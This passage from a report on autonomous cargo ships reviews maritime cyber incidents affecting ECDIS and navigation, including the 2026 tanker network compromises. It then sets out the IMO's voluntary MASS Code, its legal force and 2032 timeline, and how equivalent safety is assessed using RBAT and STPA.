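Both kinds of shared failure have happened in service. BIMCO describes a newly built bulk carrier on which a virus had infected both ECDIS networks, and another ship that lost all its ECDIS computers at sea after a software update. The manufacturer's technician had supplied the update during the previous port call, but the computers' operating systems were too old to run it.

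Updating one unit first, and the other only once the first was working properly, would probably have kept the second ship from losing both. It would not stop an infection from spreading between networked units. Preventing that requires separating the units or running different software on the backup. A second make of ECDIS costs more and gives officers two systems to learn. The extra training is a drawback on a crewed bridge, but it matters less on a ship where navigation software reads both units.

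### A demonstration at sea

In *An Attack on an Integrated Navigation System*, Lund, Hareide and Jøsok (2018) described a compromised chart display on a ship off the Norwegian coast whose navigation network had no internet connection. The position on that display drifted away from the ship's true track, while an unaffected display showed the correct position. An officer who looked only at the compromised display would have seen a believable but wrong position, even though nothing was wrong with the satellite receiver.

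The ship's owner and the system's supplier helped plan the trial. The trial therefore shows that a displayed position can be false in this way, but not how easily an outsider could cause this.

An automated ship needs to check its satellite position against radar, and this check is only as reliable as the computer that runs it. If one computer draws the chart, compares the positions and raises the alarm, a fault in it can make all three fail. The comparison should run on a separate computer that gets its data directly from the satellite receiver and the radar.

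Hareide argues in *Enhancing Navigator Competence by Demonstrating Maritime Cyber Security* that navigators need practical examples of how an attack can distort their view of the situation. Such examples could have helped the officers of the infected bulk carrier that BIMCO describes. They mistook the virus for a technical fault, and a visiting technician found it only after long troubleshooting.

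### Malware and computer failures in service

The cases below include two in which nobody attacked the ship, because they show what losing these computers does to navigation.

| Case | What went wrong | Effect on navigation or control |
|---|---|---|
| New bulk carrier in port | A virus infected both ECDIS networks | No working ECDIS; sailing delayed for several days |
| Ship at sea in heavy traffic | An update crashed outdated computers | Nearly all navigation systems lost |
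| Ship with a pilot aboard | Outdated computers crashed | ECDIS lost until a restart |
| Ships of an owner infected through two port agents | Ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays | None; only business networks suffered |
| Large ship bound for New York, 2019 | Malware degraded the onboard computer system | None on essential control systems |
| Fleet-management servers of the classification society DNV, 2023 | Ransomware ashore | None |
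| Two tankers bound for Texas, August 2026 | Hackers apparently compromised the ships' networks | None reported by US agencies; Iranian media claimed otherwise |
| Gas carrier bound for Europe, reported September 2026 | The crew suspected an attack after a systems failure | Some systems failed; cause not established |

The first four cases come from BIMCO, which gives no names or dates, so outsiders can't check them. They are still the most detailed published accounts of what happens on the bridge. The bulk carrier was designed to navigate without paper charts, so it had none to fall back on. The delay and repairs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and nobody established how the virus got aboard.

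The ship that lost its computers at sea was in heavy traffic and reduced visibility. Its crew navigated for two days with one radar and backup paper charts. On the ship under pilotage, the master and pilot navigated by eye and radar while the computers restarted. The master told investigators that such crashes were frequent, called them "gremlins", and said the owner had ignored repeated requests for servicing.

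In both cases, people used their own skills to take over from the failed computers. A ship with no one on the bridge would need another system to take over, and that system should not depend on the failed computers.

In February 2019, a large ship on its way to New York reported a serious cyber incident, which the US Coast Guard described in a safety alert that July. A team led by the Coast Guard found that malware had badly degraded the onboard computer system but had not affected essential control systems. The ship had no effective security measures, and the Coast Guard concluded that its critical control systems had been exposed. The crew already knew that the network was risky but used it for official business, including updating electronic charts.

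On 7 January 2023, ransomware hit the onshore servers for ShipManager, software that DNV sells to shipping companies for managing maintenance, records and other fleet business. DNV shut the servers down. It counted 70 affected customers and around 1,000 vessels, according to Riviera's *DNV reports cyber attack on its ShipManager software*. None of the vessels lost the ability to operate. They could still use the software's offline functions, and the attack reached no other onboard systems, according to DNV's *Cyber-attack on ShipManager servers* (2023).

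The incident was therefore less serious than "a thousand ships affected" suggests. It still shows how a failure at one supplier can affect a large fleet at once, and why the offline functions mattered. If a remote operations centre loses its servers in the same way, every ship it controls loses its operator, so each ship needs enough capability aboard to stay safe on its own.

### The tanker cases of 2026

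In the most recent and most disputed cases, US Coast Guard and FBI teams boarded two foreign-flagged ships in the Gulf of Mexico on 21 and 24 August 2026. The FBI said there were signs that someone had compromised both ships' networks. The Coast Guard mentioned only the first boarding, and neither agency explained the difference, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026).

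One of the ships was VL Prosperity, a very large crude oil carrier. Citing a crew member, the Iranian news agency Tasnim claimed that attackers had cut the ship's communications for 30 hours in the Strait of Gibraltar and interfered with its engine-room systems. The Maritime Executive's *USCG and FBI Investigate Cyberattacks on US-Bound Tankers* reports both this claim and the American account. A Coast Guard spokesperson quoted in Greig's (2026) *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* said there were "no reports of operational disruptions" or of danger to the crew.

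Iranian state media had reason to present American-bound ships as vulnerable, and the US government had reason to play the matter down. The American agencies' statement is the better evidence because they had inspected a ship, while Tasnim cited only one unnamed sailor. Still, an absence of reports is weaker evidence than a published finding that nothing happened. For now, the VL Prosperity incident appears to be a network compromise, but there is no proof that outsiders controlled the ship's engine.

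The gas carrier's failure came a month later. gCaptain's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) relied on people familiar with the matter, and the crew's suspicion does not confirm an attack. BIMCO's bulk carrier case shows that crews can mistake a virus for an ordinary fault, and a crew that has been reading about hacked tankers could easily make the opposite mistake.

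By late November the number had grown to as many as 50 tankers and chemical carriers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Maritime Executive's *WSJ Report* (2026). The Coast Guard had boarded at least four more ships. Some crews had received bomb threats or threatening messages on their phones, and VL Prosperity reportedly received a ransom note. The total appears to include suspected attacks of very different seriousness, so it can't be taken as a count of ships with compromised navigation.

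One tanker approaching Italy had sailed erratically, which is the closest the reports come to describing an effect on steering. This is weak evidence that the ship was compromised, because interference with satellite signals can make a normal track look erratic.

American officials suspected Iran, and some people suggested that Russia might be responsible. The Trump administration said it had found no evidence of Iranian involvement, and one official called the incidents "little more than a minor nuisance". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *US Coast Guard investigates wave of cyberattacks and bomb threats* that it was still unproven in early December who was responsible.

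A 30-hour loss of communications, which Tasnim claims occurred, would be a serious inconvenience on a conventional tanker, but the crew could still see, steer and run the engine. On a remotely operated ship, the same failure would cut off the operator for 30 hours. An incident accurately reported as having "no effect on navigation" on a crewed ship could therefore have disabled a remotely operated one.

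### Are ships isolated enough for this not to matter?

Some people in the industry think researchers exaggerate the danger. Dirk Fry, who chaired BIMCO's cybersecurity working group, said at the launch of an earlier version of BIMCO's guidelines that significant incidents had caused severe financial losses but "little or no safety impact", according to PortNews. The confirmed attacks in the table mostly support this. They locked business files and delayed ships, and none is known to have put a ship aground.

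BIMCO suggests several reasons why attacks on the systems that control machinery and navigation are less common than attacks on office systems. Many of these control systems still have no outside connection, and the risk of endangering lives may deter some criminals. BIMCO also notes that control systems rarely have the monitoring that would reveal an attack and that many attacks never become public, which partly explains why so few cases are known. Lund and colleagues wrote in 2018 that security companies may have an interest in exaggerating the problem, but victims probably under-report it. Without systematic studies, they added, nobody knew the overall state of security at sea.

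BIMCO's risk assessment method helps to distinguish the two sides' arguments. It multiplies the likelihood of an incident by its impact. Likelihood is threat times vulnerability, and threat is the attacker's capability times opportunity times intent. A scan measures only vulnerability. A ship can have 15 known weaknesses but face little risk if nobody has an opportunity to use them, which is essentially what the Rijeka researchers concluded about their training ship.

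The objection is right about what a scan can prove, but it assumes that navigation computers are isolated. Isolation is often incomplete, and it did not protect the Norwegian ship. Ships have to keep updating their electronic charts, which the IHO calls a permanent and persistent vulnerability. Technicians, pilots and port officials also bring their own devices aboard, and BIMCO mentions inspectors who have asked to print documents from an unknown memory stick.

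Many ships are also less isolated than their crews think. BIMCO warns that people aboard and ashore may not know how equipment makers keep remote access to a ship's systems. Dyryavyy wrote in 2014 that, in NCC Group's experience, an ECDIS was commonly connected to both the ship's network and the internet. Satellite links have since become more widely available, though neither IHO nor BIMCO gives figures for how many navigation systems they reach. In the 2026 cases, according to The Maritime Executive, US agencies warned that the attackers were trying to exploit weaknesses in network equipment that is popular in shipping and connects ships to the outside world.

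The objection that navigation computers are isolated largely fails for a remotely operated ship, because the operator ashore needs a permanent link to the systems that steer it. The link gives attackers more opportunity, and a failure has a greater impact when the bridge is empty. If the link tripled the opportunity score and the missing crew doubled the impact score, the risk under BIMCO's method would be six times as high with the same software. These scores are judgments, not measurements, but an owner who converts an existing ship to remote operation cannot keep using a risk assessment that assumed its systems were isolated.

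The problem may appear first in the engine room. BIMCO says that devices monitoring engine performance are often connected to the internet and usually have minimal security. The engineering watch was also the first job that Norway's operators began to move ashore. Their equipment may be much better protected than average, but the flag administration should ask for evidence before it lets the chief engineer move ashore.

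## The IMO code for autonomous ships and its legal force

A flag administration can use the MASS Code to demand evidence before a chief engineer starts working from shore, but no treaty requires it to use the Code. The IMO plans a binding version for 2032, and until then each state decides how much legal force the Code has.

### How the Code came about

The IMO's committees for safety, legal affairs and port formalities each began a scoping exercise of their treaties in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The safety committee finished in 2021 and prioritized six treaties: SOLAS, COLREG, STCW and the conventions on load lines, search and rescue, and tonnage. It began drafting a single code in 2022 and hoped to finish by 2024, according to *Keynote speech*, a presentation by the Japanese ship-technology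 association JSTRA.

In a submission to the committee (IMO, 2022), Japan and Russia argued for starting with a voluntary version. They agreed that a mandatory code was essential but expected ships to begin operating before one was ready. Interim guidelines would cover those ships and provide experience that could inform the binding rules.

The committee also wanted a goal-based code, which sets the result a ship must achieve and lets the designer decide how to achieve it. A traditional rule might specify the view from the bridge windows, which can't be applied to a ship without a bridge. The drawback of a goal-based code is that someone, usually the flag administration under the Code, has to judge whether a new design achieves the result.

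States were still working on the human-element chapter in 2025, after the 2024 deadline had passed. The Council of the EU's *Preparation of IMO/MSC 110* (2025) shows that Germany drafted amendments to the chapter in March for the committee's June session. A working group then met from 29 September to 3 October, largely to settle the remaining human-element provisions.

It left open whether an officer ashore can legally keep a ship's watch. STCW requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. The draft allowed a flag administration to treat a remote operations centre as such a location. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), one delegation objected that there was too little experience of these centres to decide this, and that the Code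 should not change mandatory watchkeeping rules. The provision stayed in. A flag administration can now cite the voluntary Code to support this reading of STCW, a binding treaty, but other states do not have to accept that reading.

The committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026 and invited governments to give effect to it on 1 July.

### Goals, functional requirements and expected performances

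The Code has 24 chapters in three parts. Part I (chapters 1 to 4) covers its purpose, scope, structure and definitions. Part II (chapters 5 to 15) sets out principles for every ship under the Code, on subjects including certificates, risk assessment, software, security, crewing and maintenance. Part III (chapters 16 to 24) covers particular functions, such as navigation, connectivity, firefighting and machinery. The flag administration can agree to waive chapters of Part III, depending on which of the ship's functions are automated or remotely operated.

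Although people usually describe the whole Code as goal-based, the committee's own report calls Parts I and II prescriptive. Only Part III has the full goal-based structure, which works on three levels. For following a route, they are:

| Level | What it does | Example from the navigation chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States the purpose of the whole chapter | Provide for safe navigation |
| Functional requirement | States what the ship or system must be able to do | Carry out the voyage plan safely, with appropriate monitoring |
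| Expected performance | Describes how a design can show that it does this | Stay within predefined limits of deviation; alert the master if conditions call for a change of plan; continuously monitor progress |

The Code does not give a figure for the permitted deviation. The designer might propose 200 metres in open water and 30 in a channel, and the flag administration would decide whether to accept those limits.

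A ship counts as meeting a functional requirement if it meets all the expected performances under it, or if it shows that part of the design follows existing IMO rules and the rest meets the relevant expected performances. This gives designers some certainty, but it makes any omission from the expected performances more serious. For example, software fed with Rosco Poplar's false position could have appeared to satisfy all three expected performances in the table. The administration can ask for more evidence than the Code lists, and it should do so for position checks.

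The connectivity chapter contains no expected performances. It calls for a connection "adequate to ensure the safe operation" of the ship, so the owner and the administration have to work out together what is adequate. Two administrations could reasonably reach different answers for the same ship.

### Which ships the Code covers

A ship has to pass several tests before the Code applies:

- It is a cargo ship to which SOLAS chapter I applies.
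- It has systems that enable autonomous or remote operation.
- Its flag administration considers compliance with other applicable instruments "impracticable or insufficient".
- It is not a high-speed cargo craft under SOLAS chapter X, a warship, a naval auxiliary or a government ship on non-commercial service.

The Code covers both the ship and any associated remote operations centre. It applies to each autonomous or remote function separately, so having people aboard does not exempt a ship.

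The flag administration's judgment is the least predictable of these tests because the chapter on application gives no criteria for it. Compliance with existing rules might plausibly be impracticable where a rule was written for a ship with someone on the bridge, and insufficient where the rules do not cover software that chooses the ship's course. The Code could therefore apply to one of two sister ships with identical software and not the other, because they fly different flags.

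The Code also has a second definition of MASS besides the general one. Its chapter on application says that, within the Code, the term means a ship to which the Code applies. A ship that steers itself across an ocean might therefore fit the general definition but not be a MASS for the Code's purposes, if its flag administration thinks the existing rules are enough.

### A lookout that only advises

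It is harder to tell whether the Code applies to a ship with a camera system that watches the sea, recognises other vessels and warns the officer, but has no connection to the helm. This matters to owners because a ship under the Code needs an additional certificate, additional surveys and a risk assessment.

A literal reading suggests that such a system is autonomous, because the IMO counts acquiring or analysing information as a control action in itself, and the camera system does both without human help. The navigation chapter also lists situational awareness as a function that can be autonomous even if no other function is, and the preamble covers technology that augments the crew's work.

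But this reading would also cover ordinary radars, which have acquired and analysed information for decades by automatically plotting the tracks of other ships, and nobody calls every ship with such a radar autonomous. The preamble states that enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. The definitions also distinguish an "agent", which performs control actions, from autonomous equipment, which determines them. One could argue that the camera system analyses information but leaves the officer to determine what happens next. The Code does not define "determine", so this argument isn't conclusive either.

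The application test is more useful, because it turns on whether the ship can still follow the existing rules. The same camera system could give different results:

| Arrangement | Do existing watchkeeping rules still work? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The system warns an officer and a lookout who both keep their normal watch | Yes | Outside the Code |
| The system replaces the human lookout at night, and the officer stays | No; STCW allows an officer to be the sole lookout only in daylight | Probably inside |
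| The system watches an empty bridge and calls an officer when needed | No | Inside |
| The system sends its warnings to a remote operator, who keeps the watch | Only if the flag administration treats the centre as part of the bridge | Inside |

The flag administration should therefore check the watch schedule and the minimum-manning document rather than whether the manufacturer calls the product "advisory". If the product has not taken over any of the crew's tasks, the ship is probably outside the Code.

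A weakness of this approach is that people can come to depend on a tool without anyone changing the watch schedule. An officer who has received accurate warnings for six months may look out of the window less often. Marco Polo's crew had a working radar and still relied on a wrong chart display. A ship outside the Code could come to rely on a camera system that nobody has tested to the Code's standard. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee postponed the subject until after adoption. For now, a flag administration that approves an advisory lookout should ask how often it misses vessels, even if it decides the Code does not apply.

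### Certificates for ships, centres and trials

A ship under the Code should carry a MASS Safety Certificate in addition to its SOLAS certificates. The certificate's record describes the concept of operations, summarises which tasks people and software perform, lists the approved remote operations centres, and includes an analysis of where the ship departs from existing rules. A centre also needs a certificate for each ship, with a record that lists any restrictions on the centre and states what quality of connection the administration has accepted.

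Surveyors inspect both the ship and the centre every year and again after major changes, which may include a software update that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. This requirement is stricter than the type approval of the training ship's ECDIS, which remained valid after the web server inside it became obsolete. An owner who installs updates every month needs to agree with the administration beforehand on which ones count as major and require a survey, or either the surveys or the updates will fall behind.

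A certificate lapses if the owner misses a survey or moves the ship to another flag. If a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the administration should review that ship's certificate and any others it has issued to the centre. The provision does not mention certificates from other flag administrations. If a centre operates ships under three flags and one administration withdraws its approval because of a security failure, the centre could keep the other two approvals, and the administrations that issued them might not know about the failure. The binding version should require the administration that withdraws approval to tell the others.

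Provisional certificates allow a ship and its remote operations centre to start operating while tests continue. The administration can issue them before the full-scale test if the individual systems have passed their own tests and it has accepted any simulation results. It also sets the period and area of testing. The owner should add safeguards, such as keeping people aboard a ship that will eventually sail without them. The tests are one step in a longer approval process.

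During the May session, the committee noted uncertainty about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates, and a request to settle this before adoption. The adopted text assigns this to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state, but leaves open whether a flag state can choose a test area in another country's waters without asking that country. An owner would be unwise to start a trial without the coastal state's consent.

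### What "non-mandatory" means

The resolution that adopted the Code invites governments to apply it, recommends that they tell shipowners about it and urges them to facilitate the operation of ships that comply. The Code's provisions use "should" where a binding instrument would use "shall". A ship without a MASS certificate is not in breach of SOLAS for that reason alone.

Ships that follow the Code are still bound by SOLAS. If an owner uses the Code to meet a SOLAS requirement in a different way, the SOLAS certificate should show the exemption or equivalent arrangement. The flag administration gives legal permission for this under its SOLAS powers, and the Code helps the administration decide when to use them. A state can also make the Code binding on its own ships through national law or as a condition of approval.

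Other states keep their own powers over autonomous ships. The resolution asks governments to facilitate these ships only if they are satisfied that the ships comply, and allows them to take additional safety measures within their jurisdictions. At the May session, one state insisted that the Code be consistent with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) and reasserted its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. It also wanted the preamble to emphasise liability. The adopted preamble requires conformity with UNCLOS but does not mention liability.

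Under UNCLOS, a coastal state cannot impose its own rules on the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships that are only passing through its territorial sea, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. The Code is voluntary and covers hardly any ships yet, so it is doubtful that it counts as generally accepted. If it does not, a coastal state would struggle to impose it on a passing ship, and the flag state could not treat it as proof of an accepted standard. Ports have more freedom to set conditions of entry, so an owner planning an international voyage with an empty bridge will need the agreement of the port at each end. The Japanese and Norwegian cargo ships avoid most of this problem because each sails within one country.

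### How flag states are using it

So far, there is more evidence of states working on the Code than certifying ships under it. A U.S. Coast Guard blog post of 6 August 2026 describes the Code's scope and timetable but sets no American requirement or application procedure, and a disclaimer says the post does not replace formal regulations. The post also says that the Code "entered into force" on 1 July, which makes the Code sound more binding than it is. Germany's flag administration has put IMO's *MASS Code* on its website, which helps inform shipowners but does not certify anything.

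Japan and Norway approved their best-known projects, the MEGURI ships and Massterly's centre, before the Code existed. These approvals show that a state can authorise such ships through its own procedures, but they provide little evidence of how well the Code works.

Japan and Norway have since concentrated on how to learn from experience with the Code. Japan proposed a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback, while Norway and others suggested drawing on experience with earlier IMO instruments. The United Kingdom worked on the Code's text, including the preamble, definitions and certificate forms. Russia reported on autonomous ships already flying its flag, which could be useful evidence if other states can examine the data.

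### Jobs, capacity and new technology

The Cook Islands told the committee that the draft did not give enough weight to the human element, and asked how the IMO would ensure a just transition to other work for seafarers, especially those from developing countries. The Code does not deal with this transition, but it requires remote operators to be qualified to at least the STCW standard, and an administration may count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. Experienced seafarers could therefore move into jobs ashore, but those jobs may be in another country and there may be fewer of them. The Cook Islands was worried about such a reduction, though Norway's figure of one shore engineer for three ships overstates it, because a centre also needs people to cover several shifts.

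Delegations also warned that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee these ships. Because the code leaves so much to the flag administration's judgment, this shortage affects safety as well as fairness. An administration without software specialists has to rely on a classification society or on the owner's account of the system. Reporting to the IMO will take up some of the same scarce staff's time, so several delegations wanted it to be practical and inclusive.

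Others feared that the Code would create barriers to technology that is still developing. The Code explicitly aims to avoid unintended barriers, and the industry group One Sea wants the IMO to collect evidence of any that appear. The concern is reasonable for a rule that specifies equipment, but weaker for requirements for testing or independent position checks, which a designer can meet in many ways.

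Some participants at the session thought the Code covered communications networks too lightly. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and an oversight mechanism like the one for the global maritime distress system. An owner can buy a second satellite terminal but can't determine alone whether a network has enough capacity for dozens of remotely operated ships in the same area to use it at once.

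### The experience-building phase and the 2032 deadline

In May, the committee agreed to an experience-building phase, in which states will gather evidence from using the Code. The working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should operate, so the committee passed the task to its next session, MSC 112, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). As of 5 December, the committee had therefore not decided what states should report, in what form or to whom.

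The working group at MSC 112 is due to draft a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. It should also prepare specific requests to the IMO's technical sub-committees, which have yet to review the adopted Code. According to the road map, states will then collect and analyse data while the IMO writes the mandatory code. Four summaries and a comprehensive report are planned for this phase. Detailed guidance on training remote operators should also come during this phase, and mandatory training standards later.

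Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* argues that the phase should be a stress test of the Code rather than a passive reporting exercise. Whether it is will depend largely on the reporting template. If states report only accidents, nobody will be able to calculate how often things go wrong. For example, if officers had to take over from the software ten times, the takeover rate would be 100 times higher over 100 hours of autonomous navigation than over 10,000. The template should therefore cover operating hours, takeovers and near misses, including those from voyages that ended safely. It should also record which provisions the flag administration waived, and why.

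There may be little to report, because almost no vessel now in service clearly falls under the Code. If the IMO accepts data only from ships with a MASS certificate, it could be writing binding rules with very little evidence. It should also accept data from domestic and smaller ships if each report states which parts of the Code the ship followed.

The road map calls for the committee to adopt the mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter XVI by 2030, and both would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The usual SOLAS procedure binds states that do not object. For example, governments have until 1 July 2027 to object to the SOLAS amendments that the committee adopted in May 2026. Those amendments will take effect on 1 January 2028 unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. The voluntary MASS Code, which the committee adopted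 at the same session, took effect within weeks.

Several delegations said it was unrealistic to adopt the mandatory code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and accepted that it might have to reconsider. The road map includes a later assessment of whether the code is mature enough and whether the date should change.

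The Code's history supports the doubters, since even the voluntary version, which binds nobody, took about two years longer than planned. SOLAS amendments normally enter into force at four-year intervals, so a similar delay after 2030 could push the mandatory code from 2032 to 2036. Writing it will also take more than replacing "should" with "shall". Words such as "adequate" and "sufficient" work when an owner and a flag administration are discussing one ship, but they will cause more trouble once a port inspector can detain a ship for not meeting them.

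A delay would leave the voluntary Code in use for almost ten years. One delegation sensibly argued that the target date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules, but ships will continue to enter service while the IMO collects its evidence. Flag administrations can make the parts of the Code they already trust a condition of approval for their own ships without waiting for the treaty.

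## The standard of safety equal to a conventional ship

A flag administration that approves a ship under IMO's voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) has to decide how safe the ship must be. The Code's basic test is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship".

This standard is a sensible starting point, since few people would accept a new kind of ship that is more dangerous. But the Code's definitions do not include "conventional ship", and its approval chapter leaves the detailed criteria for each ship to the applicant and the flag administration. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, has warned that flag states may interpret equivalence differently and so create different levels of safety. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) describe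 risk acceptance as a remaining challenge.

### Which ship and which accidents

"Expected" safety could mean the level the rules lead people to expect or the level crewed ships actually achieve. The two can differ widely. Rosco Poplar, for example, carried three GPS units and still nearly hit a reef. The safety record of crewed ships is the better baseline because an administration can measure it, but the result depends heavily on which ships the record covers.

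*From Aviation to Maritime* (Chaal, Bolbot and colleagues, 2023) gives figures of 57 total losses and a world fleet of 98,140 ships in 2019. That is about one loss per 1,700 ship-years, where a ship-year is one ship in service for one year. The rate is rough because the two figures come from different sources, which may not count the same ships. For most projects, the right baseline is a crewed ship of the same type, size and age on the same route, not the world fleet. The world fleet includes old ships crossing oceans in winter, while Yara Birkeland is a modern ship on a short coastal run. It could be much more dangerous than a crewed ship on the same run and still have a lower loss rate than the world average.

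The comparison also has to cover every type of accident, because automation might prevent collisions caused by tired officers but add groundings caused by bad position data. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) quotes EMSA figures showing that 54.2% of the marine casualties and incidents that European authorities investigated between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action. Taking people off ships would not necessarily prevent half of all accidents, because the figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented, and an automated ship still depends on the people who program, maintain and supervise it.

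A ship with an empty bridge needs much better computers than a conventional ship to be equally safe, because nobody is there to navigate by eye and radar while a crashed ECDIS restarts.

### Who bears the risk

*New ships, new rules*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, concludes that if incidents stay equally likely, removing the crew lowers the risk because nobody is aboard to be killed, so design rules could be less strict at the same level of safety. *Damage stability requirements for autonomous ships based on equivalent safety* applies this reasoning to the SOLAS rule that limits how likely a ship is to sink after a collision, and suggests that a weaker requirement might be acceptable for unmanned ships.

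This reasoning works for the risk to the crew, but much less well for the risk to people on the other ship in a collision or to a coast where spilled fuel washes up. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that over 10,000 ship-years, accidents involving conventional ships kill four of their crew and one person on another vessel, while those involving crewless ships kill three people on other vessels. Total deaths fall from five to three, but the risk to people on other vessels triples.

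The Code doesn't specify whether the first change can make up for the second. Its chapter on risk assessment refers to persons on board, the environment and the safety of the ship, but not to people on other vessels. Other provisions do protect them, such as the objective that all ships should coexist safely, but the binding version should also name people on other vessels in the risk assessment.

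The administration should ask for equivalent safety for each group separately, and make the owner justify any exception openly. People in a passing fishing boat have not agreed to extra risk from the ship, and the owner can often remove that risk by slowing down or avoiding busy waters. The drawback is that a ship that would save many seafarers might never sail because of a tiny increase in risk to others. This is a serious objection, because seafarers' lives count as much as anyone else's.

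Averages over a whole voyage raise the same problem. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), a review of work on automated driving, describes a standard called positive risk balance, which requires an automated system to perform statistically better than human drivers. Suppose a conventional ship poses one unit of risk a day everywhere, while an automated ship poses 0.2 units a day in open water and five in fishing grounds. Over 90 days in open water and ten in fishing grounds, the automated ship's total is 68 units and the conventional ship's is 100, so the automated ship is safer on average even though it exposes fishing crews to five times the risk.

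The Code supports a stricter reading, since it aims for solutions that are demonstrably safe "under all defined conditions". The route-planning software in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* similarly rejects any leg whose highest risk exceeds a set limit, even if the average is low. The owner of the imaginary ship could meet this standard by putting an officer back on watch in the fishing grounds.

### The five steps of approval

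The submitter, the Code's term for whoever seeks approval, works through five steps with the flag administration. The steps can overlap, and a complex or novel ship needs more detailed documents. The assessment at every step is based on the concept of operations.

| Step | What the submitter documents |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Concept of operations; outline design; high-level risk assessment; first versions of the approval basis and the register of actions still to complete |
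| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment; more detailed design documents; division of tasks between people and software, including in emergencies; departures from existing rules; plan for verification and validation |
| 3. Testing, simulation and other checks | Procedures before each test; reports afterwards that link the results to the design and the plan |
| 4. Final approval | Final design and test reports; summary of the case for equivalence; proposed surveys, restrictions, training and maintenance |
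| 5. Operation | Updated documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change |

The approval basis is the most important of these documents because it contains the requirements that the ship must be shown to meet. The administration approves it at the end of the first step, but according to the IMO annex, it is expected to change significantly during the process, and test results may be a reason to update it.

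Some flexibility in the criteria is unavoidable with a new design, but it could also let a submitter whose ship misses a target propose a lower one. If the approval basis requires the software to detect small boats at two nautical miles and the software manages only one, the administration should make the ship sail more slowly or keep a human lookout, not just lower the requirement to one mile. It should also record every criterion it relaxes after a test, and why.

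### Two methods for assessing the risk

The Code lets submitters use any appropriate risk-assessment method and refers to several, including the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

EMSA commissioned RBAT from DNV, and the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a 2023 draft, proposed it to the IMO. RBAT is meant to assess whether new uses of automation are "as safe or safer than conventional shipping", according to Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025) in *RBAT Part 3 Method development*. They explain that it does not require an estimate of how often software will fail, because it is hard to give a programming error a probability. Engineers can measure how often a type of pump breaks down by observing many pumps, but a programming error is typically in the software from the first day and stays hidden until particular circumstances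 occur.

Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, set out 19 steps. In outline, the analyst takes one function and asks how it could go wrong: the command might not come, for example, or might come too late. The analyst then rates the risk on three factors:

- **Exposure:** how much of the time the ship is in conditions where the failure could cause an accident. More than 10% of operating time in that phase of the voyage counts as high, and less than 1% as low.
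- **Severity:** the worst credible outcome if nothing stops it, including deaths on other ships, small boats and kayaks.
- **Mitigation:** how many independent measures could prevent that outcome. Fault detection built into a standard system counts as moderate protection, and each independent measure usually raises the rating by one level.

One worked example is a ship without a valid voyage plan, which could take an arbitrary course and run aground. Three measures might prevent this. The autonomous navigation system could turn the ship away or hold its position after a warning from the collision and grounding avoidance system. The remote operator could notice the danger on the cameras, radar or chart and intervene. Or the ECDIS could sound a grounding alarm, and the navigation system would hold position if the operator did not respond in time.

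The analysts count only two of the three safeguards, because the navigation system's own reaction and the ECDIS alarm might fail for the same reason. With built-in fault detection, these two are enough to rate the protection "high" and the remaining risk "medium". RBAT then requires analysts to compare this risk with that of the same event on a ship with a normal-sized crew. If the two are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable.

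So even a 19-step method leaves the central comparison to judgment. The example also holds only if the two credited measures are independent. If the avoidance system and the operator's chart both used a false position like Rosco Poplar's, the ship would depend on the operator noticing something on the cameras or radar. Kvinnesland and colleagues list a detailed analysis of such shared causes as a follow-up action, and the administration should insist on seeing it.

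Chaal and colleagues criticised an earlier version of RBAT for lacking comprehensive criteria for acceptable risk. They suggested adapting aviation's safety targets, which require failures with worse consequences to be less probable. They acknowledged that experts generally advise against moving such criteria between industries, because the economics differ. Numerical targets would make approvals more consistent, but someone would still have to estimate the probability of a hidden software error.

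STPA starts from how the ship is controlled rather than how its parts fail. In Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's handbook, the analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. The analyst next looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and finally works out how each could happen.

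In an STPA of a ship near a reef, the loss is a grounding and the hazard is being too close to shallow water. The navigation software controls the rudder and receives the ship's position as feedback. An unsafe control action would be to hold course when the ship needs to turn. The software could do this because the receiver gave it a false position without warning, even if the software and the rudder worked as designed. The analysis leads to a requirement, such as checking the position against radar. It doesn't show how the finished ship compares with a crewed one, so a submitter who uses STPA still needs a separate argument for equivalence.

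### When a change reopens the assessment

If a change in the original assumptions, systems or equipment alters the concept of operations, the submitter should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The administration may decide how much to repeat. The Code gives the example of a remote operations centre whose operators have approval to control one ship. If the centre adds a second ship, the assumptions behind the first approval may need to be reviewed, even though nothing on the first ship has changed.

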